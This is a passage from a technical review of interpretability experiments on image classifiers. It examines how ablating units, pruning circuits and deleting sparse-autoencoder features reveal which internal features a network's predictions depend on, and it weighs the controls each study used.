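Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by their effect on a class rather than by the concept they matched, so this experiment did not ablate "snow". They came closer to concept ablation in a network that generates pictures of churches, where they removed the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, and the network filled the gaps with the walls and windows behind the trees. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so choosing the units that best matched trees did not find everything that produced them.

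The ski-resort results are also accuracies, not logits, so they do not show whether the network began to label ski resorts as other snowy places or as something unrelated. Labeling them as other snowy places would suggest that it still detected the snow.

### Do selective units matter?

Two years earlier, a similar experiment had led to the opposite conclusion about units that respond to recognisable things. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a class-selectivity score:

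selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero and measured how much the network's loss, the error that training minimises, rose over all test images. In a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity barely predicted the rise, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers there was no relationship. In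 a blog post about the work, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones. In the research paper, Morcos and colleagues went further and suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying them might mislead researchers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the deletions but measured accuracy for each class separately. In AlexNet, an older image network, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy over 365 scene classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy barely reflects such losses, because a 23-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that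 responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when removed.

Removing a more selective unit lowered overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but lowered accuracy more for the class most affected by the removal.

With hundreds of classes and 200 test images in each, at least one class will do badly by chance after almost any change, so a drop in the worst-hit class alone may be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by deleting random combinations of units, which damaged the worst-hit class less than deleting actual units did. They also found that removing together the ten units whose removal hurt a class most lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had almost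 no effect.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, a sequel to the first study, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. On CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Networks therefore do not need to develop selective units, but a network that has developed them may still depend on them. Zhou and colleagues' class-by-class deletions are the relevant evidence on whether an existing classifier uses beds to recognise bedrooms.

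### Predicting what happens when many parts go at once

Bau and colleagues ranked units by removing them one at a time. This underrates any unit that has a substitute, as in the cat-hat classifier with two cat detectors. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, remove many parts together instead. Their method, component attribution, estimates how much each part contributes to the margin on one image. For ResNet-50, where the parts are 22,720 convolutional filters, it works as follows:

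1. Choose 5% of the filters at random, set their weights to zero and record the margin.
2. Repeat this 100,000 times with different random choices.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the list of filters left in place:

margin ≈ b + sum of w_i over the filters left in place

The weight w_i estimates how much the margin would fall without filter i, and b is a constant. Shah and colleagues tested the model on new random removals of the same size. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real margins, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of removing each filter alone. When they removed 10% of the filters, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.10. Adding up individual effects predicts joint effects poorly, and the linear model is better but far from exact.

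The cat-hat classifier shows one reason for the remaining error. Its margin is 3 if at least one of the two cat detectors works and 0 if neither does. Random removal sometimes deletes both, so the linear model gives each a positive weight. But if each detector has a 5% chance of removal, both are rarely deleted together, and each weight is only 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The linear model would then predict that removing both lowers the margin by 0.3, when it actually falls by 3.

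The weights are still useful for finding parts to remove. Shah and colleagues looked for filters with a greater effect on images of chain-link fences than on others. Removing eight of these filters lowered accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy about the same.

In another experiment, they planted the concept themselves by training a smaller network on CIFAR-10 images in which half of the airplanes carried a blue square. The network learned the shortcut, and adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. Removing 25 filters, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on those images to 84% and changed accuracy on images without the square by at most one point. This experiment is closer to global concept ablation than the ski-resort experiment is, because the filters could come from any convolutional layer and the target was a known concept. Shah and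 colleagues caution that setting weights to zero does not really remove a part of the network, because the rest of the network then receives activity unlike any it saw in training.

### Pruned networks

*Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found that pruning a vision transformer, DeiT-III, did not concentrate its computation in fewer units. Zhang deleted 70% of the network's weights and retrained it briefly, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 83.7% to 80.4%. For each of the 1,000 classes, he then replaced the activity of the 50 most important units in a layer with their averages and measured the change in the class's logit. The change was not consistently larger in the pruned network than in the original. The units also responded to about as wide a range of classes as before.

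Zhang also ran an isolation test on 100 classes, searching for the smallest circuit that could still recognise each one. These circuits had 2.5 times fewer connections in the pruned network than in the original, partly because the pruned network already had fewer connections. But they used 41.6% of the available units, compared with 29.0% in the original, at about the same accuracy. Pruning had spread each class over more units, so removing a handful of them is less informative.

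Danek and Ramaswamy, in *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks*, reverse the order and remove a concept before they prune. They divide the 512 dimensions of one VGG-16 layer into four perpendicular subspaces of 128 dimensions each. A subspace is a set of directions, so it can capture a concept that no single unit represents. Each subspace k has a matrix U_k, and the activity a is the sum of its projections:

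a = U_1U_1ᵀa + U_2U_2ᵀa + U_3U_3ᵀa + U_4U_4ᵀa

To delete a concept, Danek and Ramaswamy leave out its term. Filters used mainly for that concept then contribute little to the output, so a pruning method that discards the least relevant filters tends to discard them. They remove 5% of the filters at a time, up to 80%, and retrain the network between rounds.

One test of the method used watermarks, which are common in ImageNet photographs of cartons. A network can learn to associate watermarks with cartons. In a classifier for cartons and dugongs (a sea mammal), deleting the watermark subspace before pruning gave higher accuracy than ordinary pruning, both on watermarked dugongs and overall. In a classifier for crates and packets, which look alike, it did not significantly improve accuracy on watermarked packets. The network classified only about 60% of these correctly even before pruning.

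Danek and Ramaswamy suggest that the network may have learned the watermark again in other subspaces. This is plausible, because they switch off the deletion during retraining and in the final network, so only the missing filters keep the concept out. They did not recompute the subspaces after each round, because of the computation required, and so did not test this explanation directly. Deleting a subspace also removes a quarter of the layer's dimensions, which may contain more than the watermark.

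### When one unit serves several concepts

The bed unit is easy to interpret because its concept explains why removing it lowers accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels, but other units are harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a neuron polysemantic if two different concepts activate it strongly and interventions on it affect the network's behaviour for both. Suppose a unit responds to both dogs and violins, and removing it lowers accuracy on concert halls. The network may have used the unit to detect violins, but removing it also eliminated its response to dogs, so we can't tell from the result which response mattered.

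The opposite mistake is also possible, because a unit that affects two classes may still track only one concept. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) found 22 units in an audio network that responded to both angry and happy speech. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on both emotions, while removing 22 random units had smaller, scattered effects. Accuracy would drop in the same way whether the units detect anger and happiness separately or detect something the two share, such as an excited voice.

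The units for different concepts can overlap heavily. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) located the units for 40 concepts in an image generator. For some pairs of concepts from different categories, the intersection over union of their units reached 0.71. If both sets are the same size, they share 83% of their units. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), switching off 23 "Van Gogh" units removed the painter's style but also damaged unrelated images, such as realistic pictures of a man. Switching off 14 "dog" units, however, did not stop the generator from producing dogs.

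Such side effects may not show up in an average. Shah and colleagues removed three filters from ResNet-50 so that it would label one photograph "ballpoint pen" instead of "keyboard". The average margin over the validation images did not change, but the margins of some crossword images fell by more than 5.

One remedy is to split the unit. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) takes the image regions that activate a unit most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to that activation. If dogs and violins activate the unit through different inputs, the regions fall into two groups. The method then divides the unit's incoming weights between two subunits whose activations always add up to the original, so the split itself does not change the network's output.

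Bağcı and colleagues used the subunits to remove objects from a vision-language model's captions. To find the subunits for "cake", they asked the model whether the image contained a cake and calculated how much each subunit contributed to the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. Suppressing the main contributors removed cakes from the captions and preserved more of the other objects than suppressing whole units did. However, they set these subunits to negative values instead of zero, so some of the effect may come from adding evidence against a cake as well as removing evidence for one.

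## Pruning a network down to one internal feature

To split a unit that responds to both dogs and violins, researchers have to know which earlier parts of the network produce each response. They look for those parts with local circuit experiments. They pick one feature, usually a single unit, and delete as much of the network before it as they can without changing the feature's responses. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin and colleagues did this for hundreds of units in networks trained on ImageNet.

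### Scoring connections by their effect on the feature

They deleted kernels, the small grids of weights that each connect one channel to one channel in the next layer. If a is the kernel's output at one position in the image and f is the activity of the chosen feature, the kernel's score on that image is

score = average over positions of |a × ∂f/∂a|

The product estimates how much f would change if the kernel's output at that position dropped to zero. An output of 4 gives 2 whether the derivative is 0.5 or −0.5. A kernel that suppresses the feature can therefore rank as high as one that activates it, whereas Cross-Layer Attribution tends to leave out suppression.

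The experiment has three steps:

1. Add up each kernel's scores over a set of images.
2. Keep a chosen share of the kernels, those with the highest scores, and set the rest to zero without retraining.
3. Run the pruned network on the images and correlate the feature's activity with its activity in the full network.

Hamblin and colleagues tested 60 randomly chosen channels in each of five networks, using 2,000 images, two from every ImageNet class. They kept between 0.1% and 99% of the kernels that lead to the feature. Two similar scoring rules, which multiply a kernel's weights by their derivatives, worked about as well as the one above. All three preserved the features better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights did.

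They then pruned AlexNet separately for each of the 896 channels in its last three convolutional layers. In a version of the network with extra training that pushed its kernels toward zero, every feature's correlation stayed above 0.99 after half of its kernels were removed. With 20% or fewer left, the results varied widely. Some features were still preserved at 0.1%, but at that level about 81% of the circuits no longer contained any path from the image to the feature.

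Hamblin and colleagues pruned the 12,864 kernels leading to channel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer down to 13, and the channel's activity stayed highly correlated with its original activity. With so few kernels, they could draw the whole remaining computation in one diagram. The strongest path through it detects a magenta dot slightly right of centre in the part of the image that the channel covers. An image generated to activate the channel strongly looks far more complicated, so someone who saw only that image would probably have guessed a more complex function.

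The same method can separate the different meanings of a single unit. One channel in the last convolutional layer responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues scored the kernels separately on the terrier images and the cylinder images. Each resulting circuit preserved the channel's response to its own images when pruned to a small number of kernels, but lost the response to the other images much earlier in the pruning. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer and differed more in later layers. As a control, they randomly split the same images into two mixed halves. The circuits for these halves overlapped heavily, and each preserved the response to the other half.

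This is good evidence that the channel combines two computations rather than detecting a hidden property that terriers and cylinders share. *PURE* (2024) splits neurons in much the same way as *DUNE*, and in one case separates "hairy dog" from "maze".

### What a preserved feature leaves open

None of these experiments involves a class prediction. The method uses only the part of the network before the feature, so its results don't show whether any prediction depends on that feature. If someone set every weight leading out of the magenta-dot channel to zero, no class logit could depend on the channel, but pruning would still find the same 13 kernels and the same correlation.

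Even for a feature that the network uses, a high correlation does not guarantee that the pruned version would be as useful to later layers as the original, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose the feature's activity on three images is 2, 4 and 6 in the full network and 1, 2 and 3 in the pruned one. The correlation is perfect. But if a unit in the next layer subtracts 3.5 and sets negative results to zero, it outputs 0, 0.5 and 2.5 in the full network and 0 for all three images in the pruned one.

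### Granular Concept Circuits

Kwon and colleagues go further by removing the circuits they find and measuring a class logit. Their search starts from units whose activation on a given image is in the top 1% across all images. It then moves forward layer by layer, adding a unit if two scores are high enough.

The neuron sensitivity score measures how much the next unit depends on the current one. Kwon and colleagues set the current unit to zero and record how far each unit in the next layer falls. They count any rise as zero and divide by the total:

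sensitivity of unit i = max(0, a_i − a_i′) / Σ_j max(0, a_j − a_j′)

Here a_i is the normal activity of unit i, and a_i′ is its activity after the deletion. If the deletion lowers two units by 3 and 1 and raises another by 2, their sensitivities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. These circuits therefore leave out suppression, although it can matter. In another AlexNet channel, which responds to circles, Hamblin and colleagues found separate kernels that lower the response to right-angled corners.

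The semantic flow score measures whether two units respond to the same things. It is the share of the current unit's most strongly activating images that are also among the next unit's. If each unit has ten such images and they have four in common, the score is 0.4. The search uses this score to exclude strong connections between units with unrelated meanings. It keeps only connections with unusually high sensitivity and above-average semantic flow, and stops when no more connections qualify.

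To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues took 100 random ImageNet images and removed the units in each image's circuits. For comparison, they removed the same number of units from outside the circuits, and the same number at random. The table gives the mean logit.

| Network | Intact | Circuit units removed | Outside units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
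| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

In ResNet-50, the logit falls by 10.76 without the circuit units, by 1.05 without the outside units and by 1.51 without the random ones. The paper gives 1.74 as the average fall for outside units across the four networks, but its figures for the individual networks average 1.60. This small error does not affect the comparison. The circuit units clearly matter more to this logit in all four networks.

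It is less clear whether they affect which class the network chooses, because the table contains only one logit per image. The network would still choose the same class if the removal lowered every logit by the same amount or scaled them all down by the same factor.

This could well happen here, because the search starts from the most active units and follows the connections through which they activate others. Removing the circuit therefore takes away a lot of activity. The random and outside units match the circuit in number but probably not in activity. A fairer control would remove units that are just as active on the same image but belong to no circuit.

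Kwon and colleagues have evidence that predictions change in three other networks, all transformers. They measured accuracy in these networks because transformers rescale their activity in a way that can hide changes in the logits. Removing the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.57% to 39.72%, while removing random units lowered it only to 72.76%. The circuits therefore affect which class these transformers predict, although accuracy does not show which wrong classes they predicted instead.

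This also differs from a global concept ablation. It covers several layers and every position, but the circuits vary from image to image and contain whatever concepts each image activates, so a large average fall does not identify the concept responsible.

The outside-unit test also does not show that the circuits are enough on their own, because Kwon and colleagues removed only as many outside units as the circuit contained. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a true isolation test in CLIP, in which keeping only a concept's circuit restored hardly any of the logit, no more than keeping a random circuit of the same size. Adding back the most active 3% of the outside features raised the logit to 50% of its normal value, and adding back 4% raised it to 98%. Adding outside features made almost no difference when a random circuit replaced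 the real one, so the real circuit was necessary but far from sufficient.

In one example, Kwon and colleagues come closer to testing a single concept. ResNet-50 mistook a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. They removed the circuits for this image one at a time and recorded the schipperke logit each time. The logit rose when they removed a circuit whose images look like soccer balls. This suggests that the circuit contributed to the mistake, but the comparison leaves out the soccer-ball logit. The prediction is corrected only if the schipperke logit becomes the highest of all the classes.

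### Links between concepts in different layers

Other methods look for connections between named concepts. In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) started with a fixed list of concepts, such as "vertical stroke", "cornered shape" and "digit 7". For each filter in a small network, they made an image of the pattern it responds to, laid this over the input, and used a trained module to score how strongly the result related to each concept. They drew a pathway between two filters in neighbouring layers if the first filter's score for one concept correlated strongly, across images, with the second filter's score for another.

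Such a correlation is weak evidence that one concept helps to produce the other. "Cornered shape" and "digit 7" will rise and fall together because sevens have corners. Mu and colleagues therefore tested the pathways by setting their connections to zero. Their first network sorts handwritten digits into even and odd with 99.6% accuracy. Cutting a few pathways barely reduced accuracy, which they attributed to other pathways carrying similar information. After they cut nearly 30%, accuracy fell sharply to about 50%, no better than guessing. Cutting connections outside the pathways did much less damage, and accuracy was still around 60% after nearly 95% of them were cut.

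The pathways clearly include connections the network needs. But the experiment cuts pathways for all concepts together, so it does not show that the network uses "cornered shape" in particular. A researcher who cut only a few pathways would have wrongly concluded that they hardly matter.

The second network sorts animals into carnivores and herbivores, with a 60:40 split between the two answers. Cutting the pathways lowered its accuracy to 40%, while the other pruning methods lowered it to about 60%. Mu and colleagues argue that a result worse than guessing means the cuts disrupted essential semantic structure. A simpler possibility is that the methods did equal damage but left the network with different default answers, since a broken network scores 60% if it always gives the more common answer and 40% if it always gives the rarer one. Reading both logits for each image would settle this,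 because a network stuck on one answer gives that class the higher logit for every image.

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, work without a list of concepts. They divide images into regions according to the network's own activity and group similar regions at each layer. Each group is a concept, and its average activity is the concept's centre. To measure the link from an earlier concept to a later one, they:

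1. Train a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's regions from random images, which gives a direction for that concept.
2. Take each example of the later concept and calculate whether a tiny step along this direction in the earlier layer would bring the later layer's activity closer to the later concept's centre.
3. Use the share of examples for which it would as the strength of the link.

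A strength of 0.9 means the step helps in nine examples out of ten. It does not measure how much the step helps, so a very consistent link can still have almost no effect.

For 50 ImageNet classes, Kowal and colleagues also suppressed concepts at four layers at once. They picked a concept at random at each layer and subtracted an increasing amount of its centre from the activity. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, which is some evidence that the network uses the concepts. However, they didn't follow one concept through all four layers, and random directions are a weak control. A centre is an average of real activity, so subtracting it probably reduces the network's overall activity more than subtracting a random direction does.

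They also checked the links against class logits by running a concept's image regions through the network with everything else blanked out and adding up the logits for the class. Concepts with stronger paths to the class tended to have higher totals. The total also depends on the number of regions in a concept, because the logits are summed rather than averaged.

One of their examples shows how such a map can help explain an error. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebars matched concepts from the tricycle map, but the collapsible hood and the background matched concepts from the rickshaw map. Kowal and colleagues say this may have caused the mistake, but they did not test that explanation by removing the hood concept.

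### Pruning for a class output

The pruning method of Hamblin and colleagues also works when the chosen feature is a class logit. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) applied it to each of the 1,000 classes in AlexNet and found that a median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score.

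In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) score a class's pruned circuit by running images through the full network and replacing that class's logit with the circuit's. They leave the other 999 logits unchanged. The score is the share of the class's images that the network still labels correctly, minus the share of other images that it wrongly assigns to the class. This tests classification better than a correlation or a fall in one logit does, because it compares the circuit's logit with the full network's logits for the other classes.

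The size of the circuits depends heavily on the procedure. Andrade and Konkle's circuits kept 90.9% of the full network's score on new images, with an average "sparsity" of 45.3%. Whether that figure counts connections kept or removed, about half of the network remained, ten times as much as in the other result.

With a median of 13.3% of the connections left, the median score was 188% of the full network's. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to manage competition between classes. The scoring may also contribute to the increase. Andrade and Konkle first delete the connections with the lowest estimated contribution, which appear to include those that lower the class's logit. They then add a constant to the circuit's logit, chosen to give the best score. A circuit that outperforms the network in this way poorly describes how the network makes its predictions.

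In *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) prune positive and negative connections separately to keep them in balance. Their circuits contain 6% of the network and are 2% more accurate than the full network, so the excess accuracy has almost disappeared.

Zhang avoids the problem by searching for circuits that reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes. The search compares the class's logit with the highest rival logit and replaces everything outside the circuit with average activity. Deleting parts of a transformer normally causes its rescaling steps to amplify what remains, so a few remaining parts can make up for many deleted ones. Zhang limits this amplification. In this version of his study, circuits in the unpruned vision transformer contain 15.0% of the possible parts on average,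 about half the share given earlier.

He also checked that these circuits contain what the classes depend on. He deleted 70% of the network's weights, then restored some of the deleted weights in one class's circuit. This undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere did.

Class circuits have the opposite limitation to feature circuits. A class circuit may carry several concepts at once, like the 20 ski-resort units that Bau and colleagues removed, so it cannot show what the network would predict if only the snow concept were removed.

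### Combining the tests

Testing whether a class depends on a feature takes both kinds of experiment, and it makes sense to start by finding what builds the feature. For example, pruning can reveal that a channel combines terriers and metal cylinders. Removing the whole channel would then mix the effects of losing two concepts, but the researcher can instead cut only the inputs that carry one of them.

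The researcher then removes the feature itself, at every position and in every layer where the concept appears, and reads all the logits for each image. Deleting the whole circuit that builds the feature would be a mistake, because many other features usually depend on its early kernels. In the 2026 AlexNet study, the average class circuit kept about 93% of the first layer's weights, so removing those weights would affect nearly every class. As a control, the researcher can remove other features that are equally active on the same images.

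For the tricycle, this would mean removing the hood concept and comparing the tricycle and rickshaw logits. If the rickshaw logit falls below the tricycle logit, the mistake depended on the hood. If both fall by the same amount, the hood was equally strong evidence for both vehicles and does not explain the choice between them. If neither changes, the network may not use the hood, or another feature may supply the same information. To test for such a feature, the first candidates to remove along with the hood are other features built from the same kernels.

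## Removing an aircraft feature in one place and everywhere

Sharma deleted single features from his aircraft classifier, either at one position or at all 49, and measured how far the correct class's logit fell. He also blurred the part of the photograph where each feature was strongest. On average, deleting a feature at one position lowered the logit by 0.007, deleting it everywhere lowered it by 0.098, and blurring that part of the photograph lowered it by 4.503. Blurring changed 22% of the predictions, and neither kind of deletion changed any.

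### Eight features and three ways to remove them

Sharma used 10,000 photographs, cropped them to the aircraft and kept 10% for testing. The classifier predicted the correct family for 92.2% of the test photographs. For each of the SAE's 8,192 features, he collected the 50 test patches that activated it most. He looked through the 100 features with the highest average activity on their patches and picked eight that seemed to show recognisable parts of an aircraft.

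The labels are approximate. The landing-gear features, for example, sometimes respond to a nearby engine or the lower fuselage. For three of the eight features, all 50 patches come from a single aircraft family, so these features may respond to the family as much as to the part.

To delete a feature, Sharma set its strength to zero before the SAE rebuilt the activations. He measured each drop in the logit against the control run, in which the SAE rebuilt the activations with nothing deleted. As a second control, he deleted a randomly chosen feature in the same places, which lowered the logit by 0.000. This control is weak because most SAE features are inactive on any given image, and deleting an inactive feature changes nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes a stricter control for language models, which deletes other features that are active about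 as often and as strongly as the one being tested.

Sharma blurred either the single patch where the feature was strongest or the 3 × 3 block of patches around it. The table shows the results for the block.

| Feature's most common pattern | Logit drop, one position | Logit drop, all positions | Margin drop, all positions | Logit drop, 3 × 3 blur | Predictions changed by blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
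| Flap track fairings | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.000 | 5.846 | 54% |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 0.005 | 0.081 | 0.033 | 4.765 | 38% |
| Rear landing gear, Boeing 737 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.114 | 4.303 | 4% |
| Rear landing gear strut, Dash 8 | 0.008 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 5.644 | 24% |
| Windows of business jets | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 4.221 | 16% |
| Struts between biplane wings | 0.006 | 0.121 | 0.186 | 2.691 | 6% |
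| Areas near wing and engine, Boeing 747 | 0.010 | 0.237 | 0.352 | 4.629 | 22% |
| Windows of airliners | 0.014 | 0.074 | 0.016 | 3.925 | 12% |
| Average | 0.007 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 4.503 | 22% |

Blurring a random block lowered the logit by 1.074 on average and changed 4.5% of predictions.

### What one position can change

The result for one position says little about whether the network uses a feature, because the network averages all 49 positions before it classifies. Let s_p be the feature's strength at position p, and let d be its direction, the 768 numbers that the SAE adds for each unit of strength. Deleting the feature at position p lowers the logit of class c by

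s_p (w_c · d) / 49

and deleting it everywhere lowers the logit by

(s_1 + s_2 + … + s_49) (w_c · d) / 49

These formulas are approximate because ConvNeXt normally rescales the averaged numbers before the final layer. Removing a feature from a single position would lower the logit by 1 only if the feature had added 49 to that position's own score for the class.

Dividing the second formula by the first gives the feature's total strength relative to its strength at one position. With Sharma's averages, the ratio is 0.098 / 0.007, or 14. No position can contribute more than the strongest one, so a typical feature must be active at roughly 14 positions or more. For the Boeing 747 feature the ratio is about 24, so the feature covers around half of the picture. These features are much less local than labels such as "landing gear" suggest.

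The drop of 0.098 better measures how much the network uses a feature. Only the averaging and the final classifier come after the deletion, so self-repair cannot hide a larger effect the way it did in CLIP.

The unchanged predictions are less informative. The margin fell by 0.113 on average, but the correct class's probability fell by less than 0.001, so the network must already have been nearly certain on most of these photographs. Sharma tested each feature on the images where it was strongest, which are probably clear examples of their class. Photographs with margins close to zero would be a more sensitive test.

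The margins also show how the strongest rival's logit changed. Deleting the airliner-window feature lowered the correct logit by 0.074 but the margin by only 0.016, so the strongest rival's logit fell by about 0.058. This makes sense, since most of the likely rivals are also airliners with rows of windows. Deleting the Boeing 747 feature lowered the margin by about 0.115 more than it lowered the correct logit, so the strongest rival's logit rose by that amount. The 747 feature was therefore evidence against the rival as well as for the correct class. The full list of 70 logits would show which aircraft's logits rose.

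### Why blurring does so much more

Even if the blur had removed the feature at every position, that loss would have lowered the logit by only about 0.098, or 2% of the drop that Sharma measured. Nearly all of the drop must therefore come from other activity that the blur changed.

Some of that activity is probably unrelated to the labelled part. A 3 × 3 block covers up to 18% of the picture, so a blur centred on the landing gear can also obscure the engine, the wing and the fuselage. Blurring only the central patch lowered the logit by 0.478 and changed 1.5% of predictions. Blurring the whole block, which has nine times the area, lowered the logit 9.4 times as much, so the surrounding patches seem to matter about as much as the one where the feature peaks.

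Across the eight features, a large drop from blurring was not associated with a large drop from deletion. The flap-track feature had the largest effect when blurred and the smallest when deleted. The comparison with random blocks also does not show what was special about the target regions, because some of the blocks presumably fell on sky or runway. Random blocks placed only on the aircraft would be a fairer comparison.

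Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for each aircraft is spread over many features and positions. In this network, the combined effect of deleting several features is nearly the sum of their separate effects, so matching the effect of the blur would take deleting about 46 features of average effect. Experiments on groups of features in other networks support the idea that deleting one feature at a time can understate what a network uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, deleting nine features together lowered a language model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting matched sets of other features left it at 93.6% on average. That experiment deleted the features only at the last position of the prompt, which can be decisive because the model produces its answer from that position without averaging over the others.

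How spread out the evidence appears across features also depends on the SAE. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that deleting the 50 most heavily weighted features of a standard SAE lowered the accuracy of a simple video-action classifier only from 19.1% to 16.3%. Other ways of training the SAE concentrated the classifier's weight on fewer features. With one of these SAEs, deleting the top 500 features lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%.

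The SAE may also split a single concept between several features. Sharma's table contains signs of this, with separate landing-gear features for the Boeing 737 and the Dash 8, and separate window features for business jets and airliners. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes splitting, where several selective features replace a broad one, from absorption, where a feature fails to activate on some examples of its concept. For instance, a general landing-gear feature might not activate on Boeing 737s because a more specific feature covers them.

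A split between features could explain the small effects only if those features are active in the same photograph. A split by aircraft family would not explain them, because the Dash 8 feature is probably inactive on a photograph of a 737, so deleting it as well would change little.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found this kind of split in DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer. A standard SAE processes each patch separately, so its training objective would not change if an image's patches were shuffled, and it does not favour one feature that covers a whole object over several that cover scattered pieces of it. Mencattini and colleagues compared the detection score of the best single feature for each labelled object or surface with that of a linear probe. The best feature reached 57.5% of the probe's score with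 one common type of SAE, and 65.4% with a version that encouraged neighbouring patches to share features.

Sharma also trained his SAE on separate patches, so deleting his landing-gear feature may well have left part of the landing gear represented by other features. He suggests deleting groups of related features in future work. If deleting several landing-gear features together lowered the logit substantially, the concept was split among them, but if the drop remained small, the network probably relied on other parts of the aircraft.

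Suppressing a single feature can sometimes change a prediction. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained a classifier for 200 bird species on top of CLIP. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed another prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird.

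These are selected examples, so they do not show how often such changes occur. They also come from pairs of species that differ mainly in one visible trait, whereas two aircraft families may differ in many. The networks differ too, because the one Stevens and colleagues used has a transformer layer after the point where they suppressed the feature, and that layer can pick out information from particular patches instead of averaging them all.

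Stevens and colleagues also handle the SAE's imperfect reconstruction differently. They calculate what the SAE failed to reproduce and add it back after changing the feature, so the network receives its original activity minus that one feature.

### Removing the concept from the image

Blurring a square block is a crude way to remove a part from a photograph. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, remove a named concept more precisely:

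1. A multimodal language model lists concepts in the image, such as "beak" or "feathers".
2. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to each concept.
3. An inpainting model removes one concept at a time and fills the gap with plausible surroundings.
4. The classifier scores the altered image, and the drop in confidence in its original prediction measures the concept's effect.

The method uses only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on networks whose internal activity can't be accessed. On 15,380 images, removing a concept lowered ResNet-50's confidence by an average of 47%, and removing the most influential concept in each image lowered it by 94%. For regions chosen by CE-FAM, an earlier method that uses the network's internal activity, the drops were 44% and 84%.

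Russo and colleagues also report that the largest "logit" change per image averages 4.57 for ResNet-50. Their "logit" is the log-odds of the predicted class, ln(p / (1 − p)), rather than its raw logit. It equals the class's raw logit minus a combined score for all the other classes, so it behaves much like a margin. The closest figure in Sharma's study is therefore the 4.909 drop in margin from the 3 × 3 blur.

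The drops are large partly because some of the concepts name the whole object. For a photograph of a macaw, the language model proposed "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw". Removing the macaw removes the whole bird, so the classifier is unlikely to keep its answer. The comparison excluded only regions that covered at least 99% of an image. Removing random regions of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from removing a large area. Sharma's random blocks produced almost a quarter of the logit drop that his target blocks did.

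For CLIP and similar networks, Russo and colleagues corrected for size when they ranked the concepts. Removing one of the top three concepts from each image lowered the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 69% to 23%, and removing all three lowered it to 7%.

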